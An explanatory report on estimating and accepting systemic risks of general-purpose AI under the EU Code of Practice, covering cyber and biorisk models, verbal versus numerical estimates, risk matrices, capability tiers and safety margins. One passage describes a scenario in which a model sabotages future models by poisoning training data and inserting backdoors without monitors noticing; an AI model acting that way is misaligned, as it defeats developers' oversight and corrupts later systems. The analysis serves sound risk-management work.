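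In the baseline of the ransomware model mentioned above, ten groups make 200 attempts each a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total without AI is therefore about $102 million a year. This estimate multiplies best guesses, and most of the inputs have long upper tails, so the average from a full simulation would probably be higher.

To estimate what AI adds, the team used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each had to estimate up to ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which took so much work that the nine covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

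The team could compare simulated experts with human experts only on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight sets of results come from simulated experts, with no human estimates to check them against.

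In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm, most of all for phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the average, so part of the fall comes from the method.

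The two models of attacks on electricity companies are the closest to the invented example. In the larger attack, state-backed attackers cut the power to about a million customers. The simulated experts thought that current AI, meaning Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, could not yet help much with the sophisticated break-in this needs, but that an AI able to solve every task in the benchmarks probably could. Newer models have since overtaken those two, so the estimates for current AI are out of date.

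The link between benchmark scores and capability was also rough. The best system the team could find on BountyBench had solved five tasks, including some of the hardest. To place this result on a single scale of difficulty, the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The team also had no benchmark for ransom negotiation, so it used one that tests cryptography, among other things.

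The models omit two things that matter for the Code. They assume attackers have full access to the AI system, so they correspond to the last column of the invented example, which has no safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying their estimates by the chance that attackers get such access, much as the invented example does with its 40%. The models also give an expected yearly loss instead of the chance that losses exceed some amount. Rare, extreme losses matter most for systemic risks, and the team says its method handles them poorly.

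The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. A signatory could reasonably adopt the procedure, but it would need its own inputs, and human experts to provide the most important ones.

### Forecasts of epidemics

For biological risk, researchers have mostly asked for the final probability directly. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

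The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several specified capabilities, and fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was mandatory. One of the specified capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030, but when the researchers checked, models could already do it. People who underestimate how fast AI is improving will also tend to underestimate risks that depend on it, though this result doesn't show that the epidemic forecasts are wrong.

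*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. In the model, AI makes an extra 10% of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and about $8 million per death, and a reader who disagrees with either can change it and recalculate.

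The two studies estimate surprisingly similar increases, of about fivefold and sevenfold. But they define the event differently and both depend on expert judgement, so their agreement only weakly supports either estimate.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how such forecasts respond to evidence. Participants predicted the result of a randomised trial that tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, and the forecasts moved closer together. Participants had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the convergence may have come from following the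 group.

A large effect on one stage usually has a smaller effect on the overall risk. The participants thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory skills, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. In the invented example, if the model's help raised the success rate fivefold, from 2% to 10%, the total rate would rise only 2.6-fold, because most attackers would not get the help.

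### The four compulsory risks

These studies give numerical estimates for cyber offence and for the biological part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Murray and colleagues designed their procedure with all four compulsory risks in mind but have tested it only on cyber attacks. They don't claim that it works for slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

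Loss of control is hard to estimate because there are no past cases to provide a starting rate. All of the risk also counts as added risk, since nobody can lose control of a model that doesn't exist. For manipulation, an analyst would first have to define the harm and decide how to measure it. They could then apply the same arithmetic to, for example, the number of campaigns, the number of people each one reaches and the chance that it changes a result. These inputs would be even less certain than those for cyber attacks.

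### The case against such numbers

Critics of numerical estimates can point to the lack of data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites a review that found a serious shortage of data on cyber risk, especially on rare and costly events. Victims often don't report attacks, and attackers don't publish their failures. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Fifty years without a particular event are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly rate of up to about 6%. That upper limit is far too high to help choose between estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%.

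Attackers also adapt, unlike the physical faults that engineers first used these methods to study. Touzet and colleagues warn that this quickly makes models built on past data obsolete. For example, one large ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Defenders adapt too, but SaferAI's cyber models don't include their response.

Experts can also disagree widely enough to change the decision. Averaging 33% and 60% gives a number that neither group in the malware trial believed. A result such as 6.2% can look like a measurement when it is a product of guesses. Even a wide range covers only the uncertainty the analyst thought to include, so the true risk may lie outside it if attackers find a route that isn't in the model.

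These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but most apply equally to an estimate in words. A signatory that calls a risk "moderate" has the same missing data, adaptive attackers and divided experts, and the word hides these problems. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The malware trial supports this, since it traced a gap of more than 20 percentage points to one question, whether success at hacking puzzles carries over to real attacks.

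Explicit inputs also make errors easier to catch. While developing their procedure, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review. They had deliberately falsified three of them, along with the supporting reasoning, and the expert objected to all three. Nobody could run the same test on a rating such as "moderate". However, the result comes from only one reviewer, in the field with the best data.

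They also argue that numbers can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears, its makers know to look for the mistake. This works for frequent attacks such as phishing, but badly for rare disasters, because a year without a €500 million attack is almost as likely at a yearly risk of 6.2% as at 3.9%. For rare disasters, reviewers have to test the model's inputs, such as the number of attempts or the share that get past safeguards, rather than wait for the disaster itself.

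The reply therefore justifies reporting a range with its inputs and reasons, rather than a bare percentage. In the invented example, a signatory could report a risk of about 4% without the model and about 5% to 10% with it, depending on how much the model helps attackers. It would add that the range reflects uncertainty about only one input and assumes the model attracts no new attackers, and that the 40% figure for how often attackers get past safeguards needs testing. An AI Office official who thinks attackers will get past them 80% of the time can then use that number and find that the added risk doubles.

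## Making a qualitative estimate

A signatory that does not want to report a range and its inputs can report a word instead. Measure 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not favor either numbers or words.

### The formats the Code accepts

A quantitative estimate uses numbers that support arithmetic, such as a 6% chance of losing €500 million. A qualitative estimate uses words. A semi-quantitative estimate ties words to numerical bands or puts judgements on a numbered scale, such as scoring probability from 1 to 5. Such scores usually show only an order, so a probability scored 4 is higher than one scored 2, but not necessarily twice as high.

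The Code names three formats and allows others that are "adequate". A risk score is one rating for the whole risk. A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, and the estimate is one cell. A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible amount of harm, so it can show both a small chance of enormous harm and a larger chance of modest harm. The drafters gave examples only of scores and matrices.

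| Example in the Code | Type | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "moderate" or "critical" | Qualitative score | Probability and severity as separate ratings |
| "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" | Qualitative matrix | What the two words mean in numbers |
| "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage" | Quantitative matrix | Where in each range the risk lies |

The single score is the least informative, because the signatory has to estimate both probability and severity but does not have to show either. "Moderate" could describe a one-in-a-thousand chance of €10 billion of damage or a one-in-ten chance of €100 million. Gasiola and colleagues used these two cases to show how much the method of combining probability and severity matters. "Moderate" could also mean that the signatory rated only the probability, or only the severity.

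Measure 3.4 does not require the signatory to state probability and severity separately, but Measure 7.3 partly makes up for this. It requires the Model Report to justify the signatory's description of each systemic risk, including the estimate, and to give the results of the risk modelling. The AI Office can therefore expect to find in the report the views on probability and severity on which the score is based.

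### How the wording changed between drafts

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the Washington research institute CSIS. That draft had no separate measure on estimation. It would have required signatories to identify the probability of each risk arising through each pathway, and to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". It did not specify whether to use words or numbers.

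The drafters were unsure whether the term "severity" could cause confusion, given that the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. They asked about this in the feedback survey on the first draft of the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A month later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) replaced the tiers of severity with "risk tiers" and added a measure under which signatories would estimate "the level of risk". They would use rigorous techniques, which could be "quantitative as well as qualitative, as appropriate". The drafters said they wanted to stay close to existing risk management standards without prescribing a process too rigid for general-purpose models.

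The March 2025 draft of the Code came closest to requiring numbers. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) wrote that signatories "shall state these estimates in quantitative terms" where possible and appropriate. For the risks that every signatory had to assess, signatories would also have to make their best efforts to use numerical indicators that gave early warning as a model approached a risk tier. They could supplement insufficient numbers with words, but could replace inadequate numbers with words only if they could still compare the result with their acceptance criteria. One of the draft's examples of a finished estimate was a percentage chance of causing a given loss in euros.

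The drafters said they made these changes because stakeholders had asked for a clearer account of what estimation involves. But the third draft also removed a requirement to define risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", because this requirement contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. The drafters also limited the duty to forecast future risk tiers to those that depend on capabilities, after stakeholders pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities.

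The final text of July 2025 dropped the preference for numbers, along with the indicators and the condition attached to qualitative estimates. Signatories also no longer have to state their forecasts of future capabilities in quantitative terms where possible, or try to express their safety margins as numbers. The final measure is stricter in one respect, since the duty itself now refers to probability and severity, while the second and third drafts referred only to a "level" of risk.

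The second and third drafts contained notes on what had changed and why. The final text has no such notes, so it does not make clear why the drafters dropped the preference. The earlier concerns about flexibility and unpredictable outcomes may explain the change, but that is a guess.

Outside comments help only a little. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft from a company that hosts openly shared AI models, mainly objects that the list of systemic risks was too speculative. It does not discuss whether estimates should use words or numbers, but one of its complaints does apply to estimates. It argues that outsiders cannot have an informed discussion with developers when a few of them choose and measure the risks themselves without making falsifiable claims.

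*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), an Oxford memo from June 2025, recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible and systematic qualitative methods where the error bars would be unacceptably large. This order of preference is much like the one the Code's drafters dropped from the final text a month later. The memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Its fifteen authors include Murray and Papadatos, who helped develop SaferAI's numerical procedure, so it is not independent support for that procedure.

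### The case for words

Some harms are hard to quantify. Caputo and colleagues find the severity of loss of control difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and they write that damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative". For such risks, they suggest choosing a set of representative scenarios and treating a complete scenario as the highest level of risk and partial versions as lower levels. If scenarios do not work either, they suggest using the model's capabilities instead.

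In one scenario from the third draft, a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors. A signatory might define the lowest level as attempting this in a test, the next as succeeding in a test without the monitors noticing, and the highest as doing it during real development. People can check which level a model has reached, but the signatory still has to judge how likely the model is to reach the next one.

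A precise figure such as 6.2% may suggest that the signatory knows more than it does. A range such as "between 1% and 20%" avoids this, and it shows the reader how uncertain the signatory is more clearly than a word like "possible". Words are better only if the signatory could not defend even a wide range, and it should then admit that.

Proportionality is a better argument for a qualitative estimate. Under the Code, the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies may shorten their Model Reports. Numerical estimates take a lot of work, and SaferAI's human experts made estimates for only one of its nine risk models. If a simple and rigorous test shows that a model cannot help with the first step of an attack, a one-sentence qualitative estimate and the test result are enough. The argument weakens as the risk grows, because a small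 error in the estimate could then change the decision to release the model.

The case for a qualitative estimate is weaker for cyber offence than for the other compulsory risks. Caputo and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where quantitative estimates may work, for three reasons. The field has mature methods that provide a baseline. Minor harms will probably appear before major ones, because attackers will exploit weak systems before hardened ones. And existing reporting systems will pick up many of the attacks.

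The memo describes numerical estimates as best practice in many safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. The Code defines best practice by what AI providers accept, so an estimate in words does not breach it just because other industries use numbers. But a signatory that rates its cyber risk only in words should expect to explain why its method is state of the art when others have published a numerical method.

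### What probability words mean

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. A 40% risk is therefore "unlikely" on the US scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The Code does not attach a percentage to the word, so a signatory could adopt either meaning or invent its own.

Two probabilities described by the same term can lead to different decisions. Caputo and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. On the climate panel's scale, both are "unlikely" and also "very unlikely", which covers anything up to 10%.

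Publishing a scale does not ensure that people read the words as intended. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, both for events described as "likely" and for those described as "unlikely".

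Printing the numerical range next to the word brought the answers closer to the panel's meaning. It also made answers more alike across the study's 17 languages, which matters for a regulator that works across the EU. Staff of the AI Office may read such words more carefully than the public does, but adding the range takes a signatory almost no effort.

### What words lose

Readers cannot reliably combine probabilities expressed in words. Suppose an attack has three steps and each is "likely", which on the climate panel's scale means at least 66%. If each step has a 66% chance once the attackers have completed the previous one, the whole attack has a 29% chance, which is "unlikely" on the same scale and probably not what someone who read "likely" three times would expect.

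The Code requires signatories to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each individual one. Separate risks can add up to a higher probability than any one of them has alone. If "unlikely" means 1% to 5% and a model poses four independent risks that are all "unlikely", the chance that at least one occurs could be from 4% to 19%.

Words can also hide disagreement, depending on the scale. In SaferAI's malware trial, the experts in one group put the attackers' chance of success at 55% to 60%, and those in the other put it at 33%. On the climate panel's scale, both groups could have chosen "about as likely as not", which covers 33% to 66% and would have hidden the gap. On the American scale, the first group would have said "likely" and the second "unlikely".

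Qualitative estimates also make it harder to score past forecasts. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 33% scores about 0.11. A forecast of "unlikely" cannot be scored this way unless the forecaster has said what probability the word stands for.

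Scoring a single forecast of a rare disaster reveals little, whether the forecast uses numbers or words. Scoring is more useful for the frequent events that go into an estimate, such as whether attackers get past a new safeguard within a month of release. Records of these scores can help signatories set the safety margin, which under Measure 4.1 must take into account the uncertainty of the assessment. The Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A signatory that has used only undefined words in its estimates cannot measure that accuracy well.

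### The faults of risk matrices

A matrix shows probability and severity separately, but it can rank risks in the wrong order, as Cox demonstrated mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). As a hypothetical example, suppose a matrix includes probability bands of 1% to 5% and 5% to 20%, and that damage from €0.5 billion to €5 billion counts as "high".

| Invented risk | Probability | Damage | Cell in the matrix | Expected loss |
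|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9% | €4.9 billion | Lower band, high damage | €240 million |
| B | 5.1% | €0.5 billion | Upper band, high damage | €25.5 million |

The matrix ranks A below B, although A's expected loss is more than nine times as large. Putting severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues read the Act, doesn't justify this ranking either, because A is also more severe.

The fault comes from the width of the cells. Expected losses range from €5 million to €250 million in A's cell, and from €25 million to €1 billion in B's. Where these ranges overlap, between €25 million and €250 million, the matrix may rank either risk first. Narrower bands would reduce the overlap but require a more precise estimate, which the signatory may have chosen a matrix to avoid. Labelling the sides with percentages and euros, as in the Code's third example, shows the bands but doesn't change the ranking.

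Cox found that risk matrices do worst when severe outcomes are rarer than mild ones, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cyber attacks plausibly follow this pattern, since catastrophic attacks are rarer than small ones.

Cox also proved that cells with the highest rating should never share an edge with cells that have the lowest. Near a shared edge, some risks on the low side have a larger expected loss than some on the high side, just as A has a larger expected loss than B. A matrix with only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ratings will therefore always misrate some risks. It needs at least one rating in between for cases that deserve a closer look.

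Numbered scores do not solve the problem, because risks with the same score can have different expected losses. Suppose a signatory multiplies a score for probability (2 points for 1% to 5%, 3 points for 5% to 20%) by a score for damage (2 points for €50 million to €500 million, 3 points for €500 million to €5 billion). A less likely but more damaging risk scores 2 × 3 = 6, and a more likely but less damaging one scores 3 × 2 = 6. At the midpoints of these ranges, the first has an expected loss of about €83 million and the second about €34 million.

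These faults matter most when a company uses the matrix to rank risks or decide what to do about them. A matrix that only displays an estimate does little harm if the underlying figures and reasons are next to it. Caputo and colleagues include a matrix in their own proposal, on the condition that each category corresponds to a quantity.

### The invented example in words

In the invented example, the yearly risk is 3.9% without the model and 6.2% with it. Suppose the signatory calls 1% to 5% "unlikely" and 5% to 20% "possible". These ranges match the two lowest bands on the American scale, where they have different names.

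| Quantity rated | Value | Signatory's invented scale | US intelligence scale | Climate panel's standard scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the model | 3.9% | Unlikely | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| Risk with the model and its safeguards | 6.2% | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Risk with the model and no safeguards | 9.5% | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
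| Rise with safeguards | 2.3 points | Unlikely | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| Rise without safeguards | 5.6 points | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The label on the signatory's scale depends on whether the signatory rates the total risk or only the risk that the model adds. The total risk is "unlikely" without the model and "possible" with it, which suggests that the model makes a real difference. But the model adds only 2.3 percentage points, and that increase, rated by itself, is also "unlikely". Both labels follow correctly from the same calculation, so a signatory that wants to look safe can report the lower one.

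A qualitative rating can also hide the effect of safeguards. In the example, removing them raises the total risk from 6.2% to 9.5%, but both figures are rated "possible". A signatory that rates only the total risk would therefore give the same rating with and without safeguards, even though the safeguards remove 60% of the added risk. The signatory has to compare the two cases in its Model Report, and needs narrower bands or actual numbers to do so.

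Every row has the same label on the climate panel's standard scale. The panel sometimes adds the term "extremely unlikely" for 0 to 5%, which would divide the rows in the same way as the signatory's scale. Many systemic risks are likely to be in this low range, so a scale designed for another purpose may be too coarse for them without such additions. The American scale does not go below 1%, so it has no term for the 0.3% yearly risk of a deadly epidemic that the median expert estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute.

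Uncertainty in the inputs also affects the rating. If the attackers' success rate with the model's help could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, the total risk is between 4.7% and 9.9%, a range that includes the boundary between "unlikely" and "possible". The accurate rating is then "unlikely to possible, more probably possible". This wording is clumsy, but it shows the reader that the signatory does not know which of the two categories the risk falls into.

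### Writing a usable estimate in words

To avoid most of these problems, the signatory should define each word by a range and print the range every time it uses the word, as the results of Budescu and colleagues suggest. An estimate written this way is semi-quantitative. It is easier to defend than a single number, because a choice between 1% to 5% and 5% to 20% is easier to justify than a choice between 6% and 7%. If the signatory cannot choose between two bands, it can name both.

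The signatory needs to rate probability and severity separately, and to specify whether each rating covers the total risk or the added risk, with or without safeguards. For harms without a natural unit, the signatory can define each severity level by an observable result. For a manipulation campaign, the levels might be that it reached a million voters, that it changed the outcome of a vote, and that a court annulled the vote.

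Confidence in an estimate is different from the probability itself. Two signatories might both call an attack "possible", but one that ran experiments for a year can be more confident than one that only discussed the question for an afternoon. The climate panel bases its statements of confidence on how much good evidence there is and how far the experts agree, and a signatory could do the same. Under the US intelligence standard, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily mix them up.

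The reasons should follow the pathway from the model to the harm, so that a reader who disagrees can identify the step they dispute. If the experts were divided, the signatory should report both views instead of choosing a rating between them.

Finally, the signatory should state what would change the rating. This is similar to Measure 7.2's requirement to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's justification for accepting the risk "would no longer hold". With bands, these conditions can be specific. In the invented example, the risk falls to "unlikely" if the attackers' success rate with the model's help is below about 3.4% instead of 5%. It rises above "possible" if the number of serious attempts grows from 20 to about 70 a year, with everything else unchanged.

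An estimate for the invented example might then read as follows:

> We estimated the probability that at least one cyber attack on critical infrastructure in the EU will cause €500 million or more of damage in the next 12 months. With the model and its safeguards, we rate this as possible (5% to 20%), near the bottom of the band. Without the model, we rate it as unlikely (1% to 5%), near the top of the band. We rate the severity as high (€0.5 billion to €5 billion) and have not estimated the chance of greater damage. Our confidence is low because we have not tested how much the model helps attackers at the hardest steps, and we have little evidence on how often they would get past the safeguards. We chose these ratings because we expect about 20 serious attempts a year, and the model makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but we think attackers will get its help in fewer than half of them.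 We would lower the rating if a study with skilled participants found that the model raises their success rate only slightly, and raise it if serious attempts more than tripled.

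## Setting acceptance criteria and deciding whether to proceed

A signatory needs a rule for deciding whether it may release its model given an estimate such as "possible (5% to 20%)". Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the signatory to write this rule into its Framework as acceptance criteria. Levy and Perl observe that no major regulatory framework has specified what acceptable risk means in measurable terms, so the signatory has to choose its own rule.

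### What Measure 4.1 requires

For each systemic risk, the signatory normally has to define risk tiers. In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk". The tiers must be measurable, each definition must refer to what the model can do, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The definitions may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do), a risk estimate or another suitable metric, but the signatory does not have to state the level of risk as a probability or an amount of harm.

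METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a tier of this kind for cyber offence. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would check the identity of users who want its advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. According to the template, its safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers. The tier does not include a probability of harm.

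A company whose model already exceeds the eight-hour threshold would also need a higher tier. METR makes the same point about its tier for chemical and biological weapons. By August 2025, the developers of three models had said their models might have reached that tier.

The signatory may use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four compulsory ones. This exception makes sense for risks to fundamental rights, because tests of a model's performance alone do not reveal them, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out. But the exception doesn't cover harmful manipulation, even though a measurable tier is also hard to write for that risk. METR's template leaves the harmful manipulation tier blank for the company to fill in.

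Finally, the signatory must describe how it will use its criteria and justify how their use "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is the most demanding clause of the measure because, although a company can define a tier from test results alone, it can hardly explain why models below the tier are safe enough without some view of how likely and severe the harm would be.

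### The loose link between estimate and decision

Under Measure 4.1, signatories deciding whether a risk is acceptable must "take into account" what they learned from identifying and analysing it, including the estimate. The Code does not specify how much weight to give the estimate. A signatory that ignored it would breach the measure, but one that considered it and then decided on the basis of a capability tier and safeguards alone probably would not. In the invented example, such a signatory could reach the same decision whether the yearly risk was 6% or 15%.

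*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why companies prefer to decide this way. It distinguishes capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than some number of percentage points. Despite their name, the Code's risk tiers are capability thresholds unless the signatory adds risk estimates to them.

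Companies can test capabilities in their own laboratories, with much less uncertainty than when they estimate harm. Estimating harm also requires information about attackers and their targets, much of which governments hold. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to trigger stronger controls.

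Anderljung was later a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code. The final text follows only half of the paper's advice, because it requires capability thresholds but makes the risk thresholds behind them optional.

The objection to this arrangement is that a capability tier is only as good as the risk estimate behind it, and the signatory does not have to state that estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, whose lead author was another vice-chair, argues that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as the number and skill of attackers. This makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too lax, but Koessler and colleagues note that it can also make one too strict, for instance if attackers cannot get access to the model or society has improved its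 defences.

Tiers for different risks are also hard to compare when the estimates behind them are unstated. A company could tolerate ten times as much expected harm from biological misuse as from cyber attacks without noticing, because the two tiers aren't measured in a common unit.

Caputo and colleagues would almost reverse the Code's order, since they treat capability tiers as a last resort. They accept that capability tests are simpler, but point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. It may also miss dangers in a model with very uneven abilities, and it does not show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed.

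Koessler and colleagues have the better argument about which threshold to apply when deciding whether to proceed, at least while risk estimates remain so unreliable. But their argument is for capability tiers that a company has derived from a limit on risk, and it gives little support to tiers set without one. Since Measure 3.4 already requires a risk estimate, a signatory could link its tiers to a risk limit with modest extra work.

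### Deriving a tier from a limit on risk

The derivation has three steps: set the limit, build a risk model, and find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the signatory in the invented example adopts a numerical tolerance (a stated maximum frequency) of 0.05 extra attacks a year, which is one extra attack of at least €500 million every 20 years.

With the example's other inputs unchanged, the added rate is 20 × 0.1 × s × (h − 0.02), where s is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and h is the success rate with the model's help.

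| Success rate with help (invented) | Added attacks a year, no safeguards | Added attacks a year, 40% get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 5% (central estimate) | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| 8.25% | 0.125 | 0.050 |

Two tiers follow from the table. If the model's help raises attackers' success rate above 4.5%, the company needs the safeguards. Above 8.25%, it needs stronger safeguards or must not release the model. Experts would still have to judge which test results correspond to 4.5% and 8.25%, and the malware trial showed how far they can disagree. But a reader of the Framework could at least see why the tiers are where they are and which would have to change if there were more attackers.

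### The safety margin

The signatory must include a safety margin appropriate for the risk when it applies its criteria. In the invented example, the margin determines whether the risk is acceptable, because the central estimate of 0.024 added attacks a year is within the limit of 0.05 but the upper estimate of 0.064 exceeds it. The upper estimate is based on attackers succeeding 10% of the time with the model's help.

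The Code lists three grounds for the margin, each with examples:

- changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, or a poor record of similar assessments;
- safeguards that turn out less effective than expected because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

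A signatory can size the margin by giving each ground its own allowance and recalculating.

| Allowance (invented) | Change in the inputs | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success with help 5%, 40% get past safeguards | 0.024 |
| Better tools after release | Success with help rises by 1 point | 0.032 |
| Tests missed some capability | Success with help rises by 2 points | 0.040 |
| Safeguards weaker than expected | 60% get past safeguards | 0.036 |
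| All three | Success with help 8%, 60% get past safeguards | 0.072 |

Applying any one of the three allowances leaves the risk within the limit, but applying all three takes the risk over it. A signatory that considered each ground separately could therefore believe it had covered them all and still have too small a margin.

Assuming that everything goes wrong at once may be too cautious if the problems are unrelated, but they will often be related. For example, a new way of prompting the model could both reveal hidden capabilities and defeat its safeguards. Instead of assuming the worst, a signatory that has run a simulation could require that, say, 95% of the simulated results fall within the limit.

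A simpler method is to divide the limit by a fixed factor, but the result then depends heavily on the factor chosen. The example passes by 0.001 if the central estimate has to be below half of the limit, but fails if it has to be below a third. Caputo and colleagues would match the margin to the likely measurement error for each type of risk, make it larger at higher tiers, and require stronger proof before anyone shrinks it at those tiers.

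### The same decision without a probability

Suppose another signatory uses only the eight-hour tier from METR's template. In its tests, the model solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert five hours, which puts it below the tier. The signatory adds two hours for better tools in the coming year and two more for capabilities its testers may have missed. The model could be at nine hours, so the signatory treats it as having reached the tier. The signatory adds the required identity checks, monitoring and refusals, has skilled testers attack them, strengthens the ones that fail, and releases the model.

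This signatory used a measurable tier, a quantified margin, and safeguards that had been tested. It would still have to give the AI Office an estimate under Measure 3.4, but its decision about whether to proceed did not depend on that estimate.

The weakness of the eight-hour tier is that it does not account for changes outside the model. If serious attempts doubled from 20 to 40 a year, the central estimate of the added rate would double to 0.048, just under the first signatory's limit, but the result under the eight-hour tier would not change. The Framework of the signatory using this tier would also contain no reason for choosing eight hours over four or sixteen, although the Code requires the signatory to justify its tiers.

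### Judging the overall risk

METR notes that the Code prescribes no method for judging whether the overall risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies' frameworks often omit this step or leave it implicit.

Risks are easy to add together when they share a unit. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is roughly the sum of the old limits.

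The rocket case also shows that a limit on one risk is hard to judge without knowing how many other risks have their own limits. If the invented signatory allowed 0.05 added events a year for each of the four compulsory risks, it would accept up to 0.20 in total. If 0.05 were the limit for all four together, an equal share would be 0.0125, and the cyber estimate of 0.024 would exceed that share even without a margin. Both calculations assume that the signatory can define events of comparable severity for all four risks, which is doubtful for manipulation.

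Ratings in words cannot be added, because they show only an order. Suppose one model has a "high" and a "low" risk, and another has two "medium" ones. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3, both models total 4. If they score 1, 10 and 100, which preserves the same order, the first model totals 101 and the second 20. The words give no basis for choosing between these scores. For the same reason, a second tier for cyber offence and a first tier for biological weapons cannot be added into a meaningful total.

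METR's template points to two partial solutions. One is to limit the chance of a particular outcome by any route, for instance by allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other is to list severe outcomes that the company must avoid. Both combine different pathways to the same harm, but neither combines different harms, such as a blackout and an epidemic. To consider different harms together, a signatory without a common unit for measuring them would need an explicit rule, such as not releasing a model that is close to the next tier on more than one risk.

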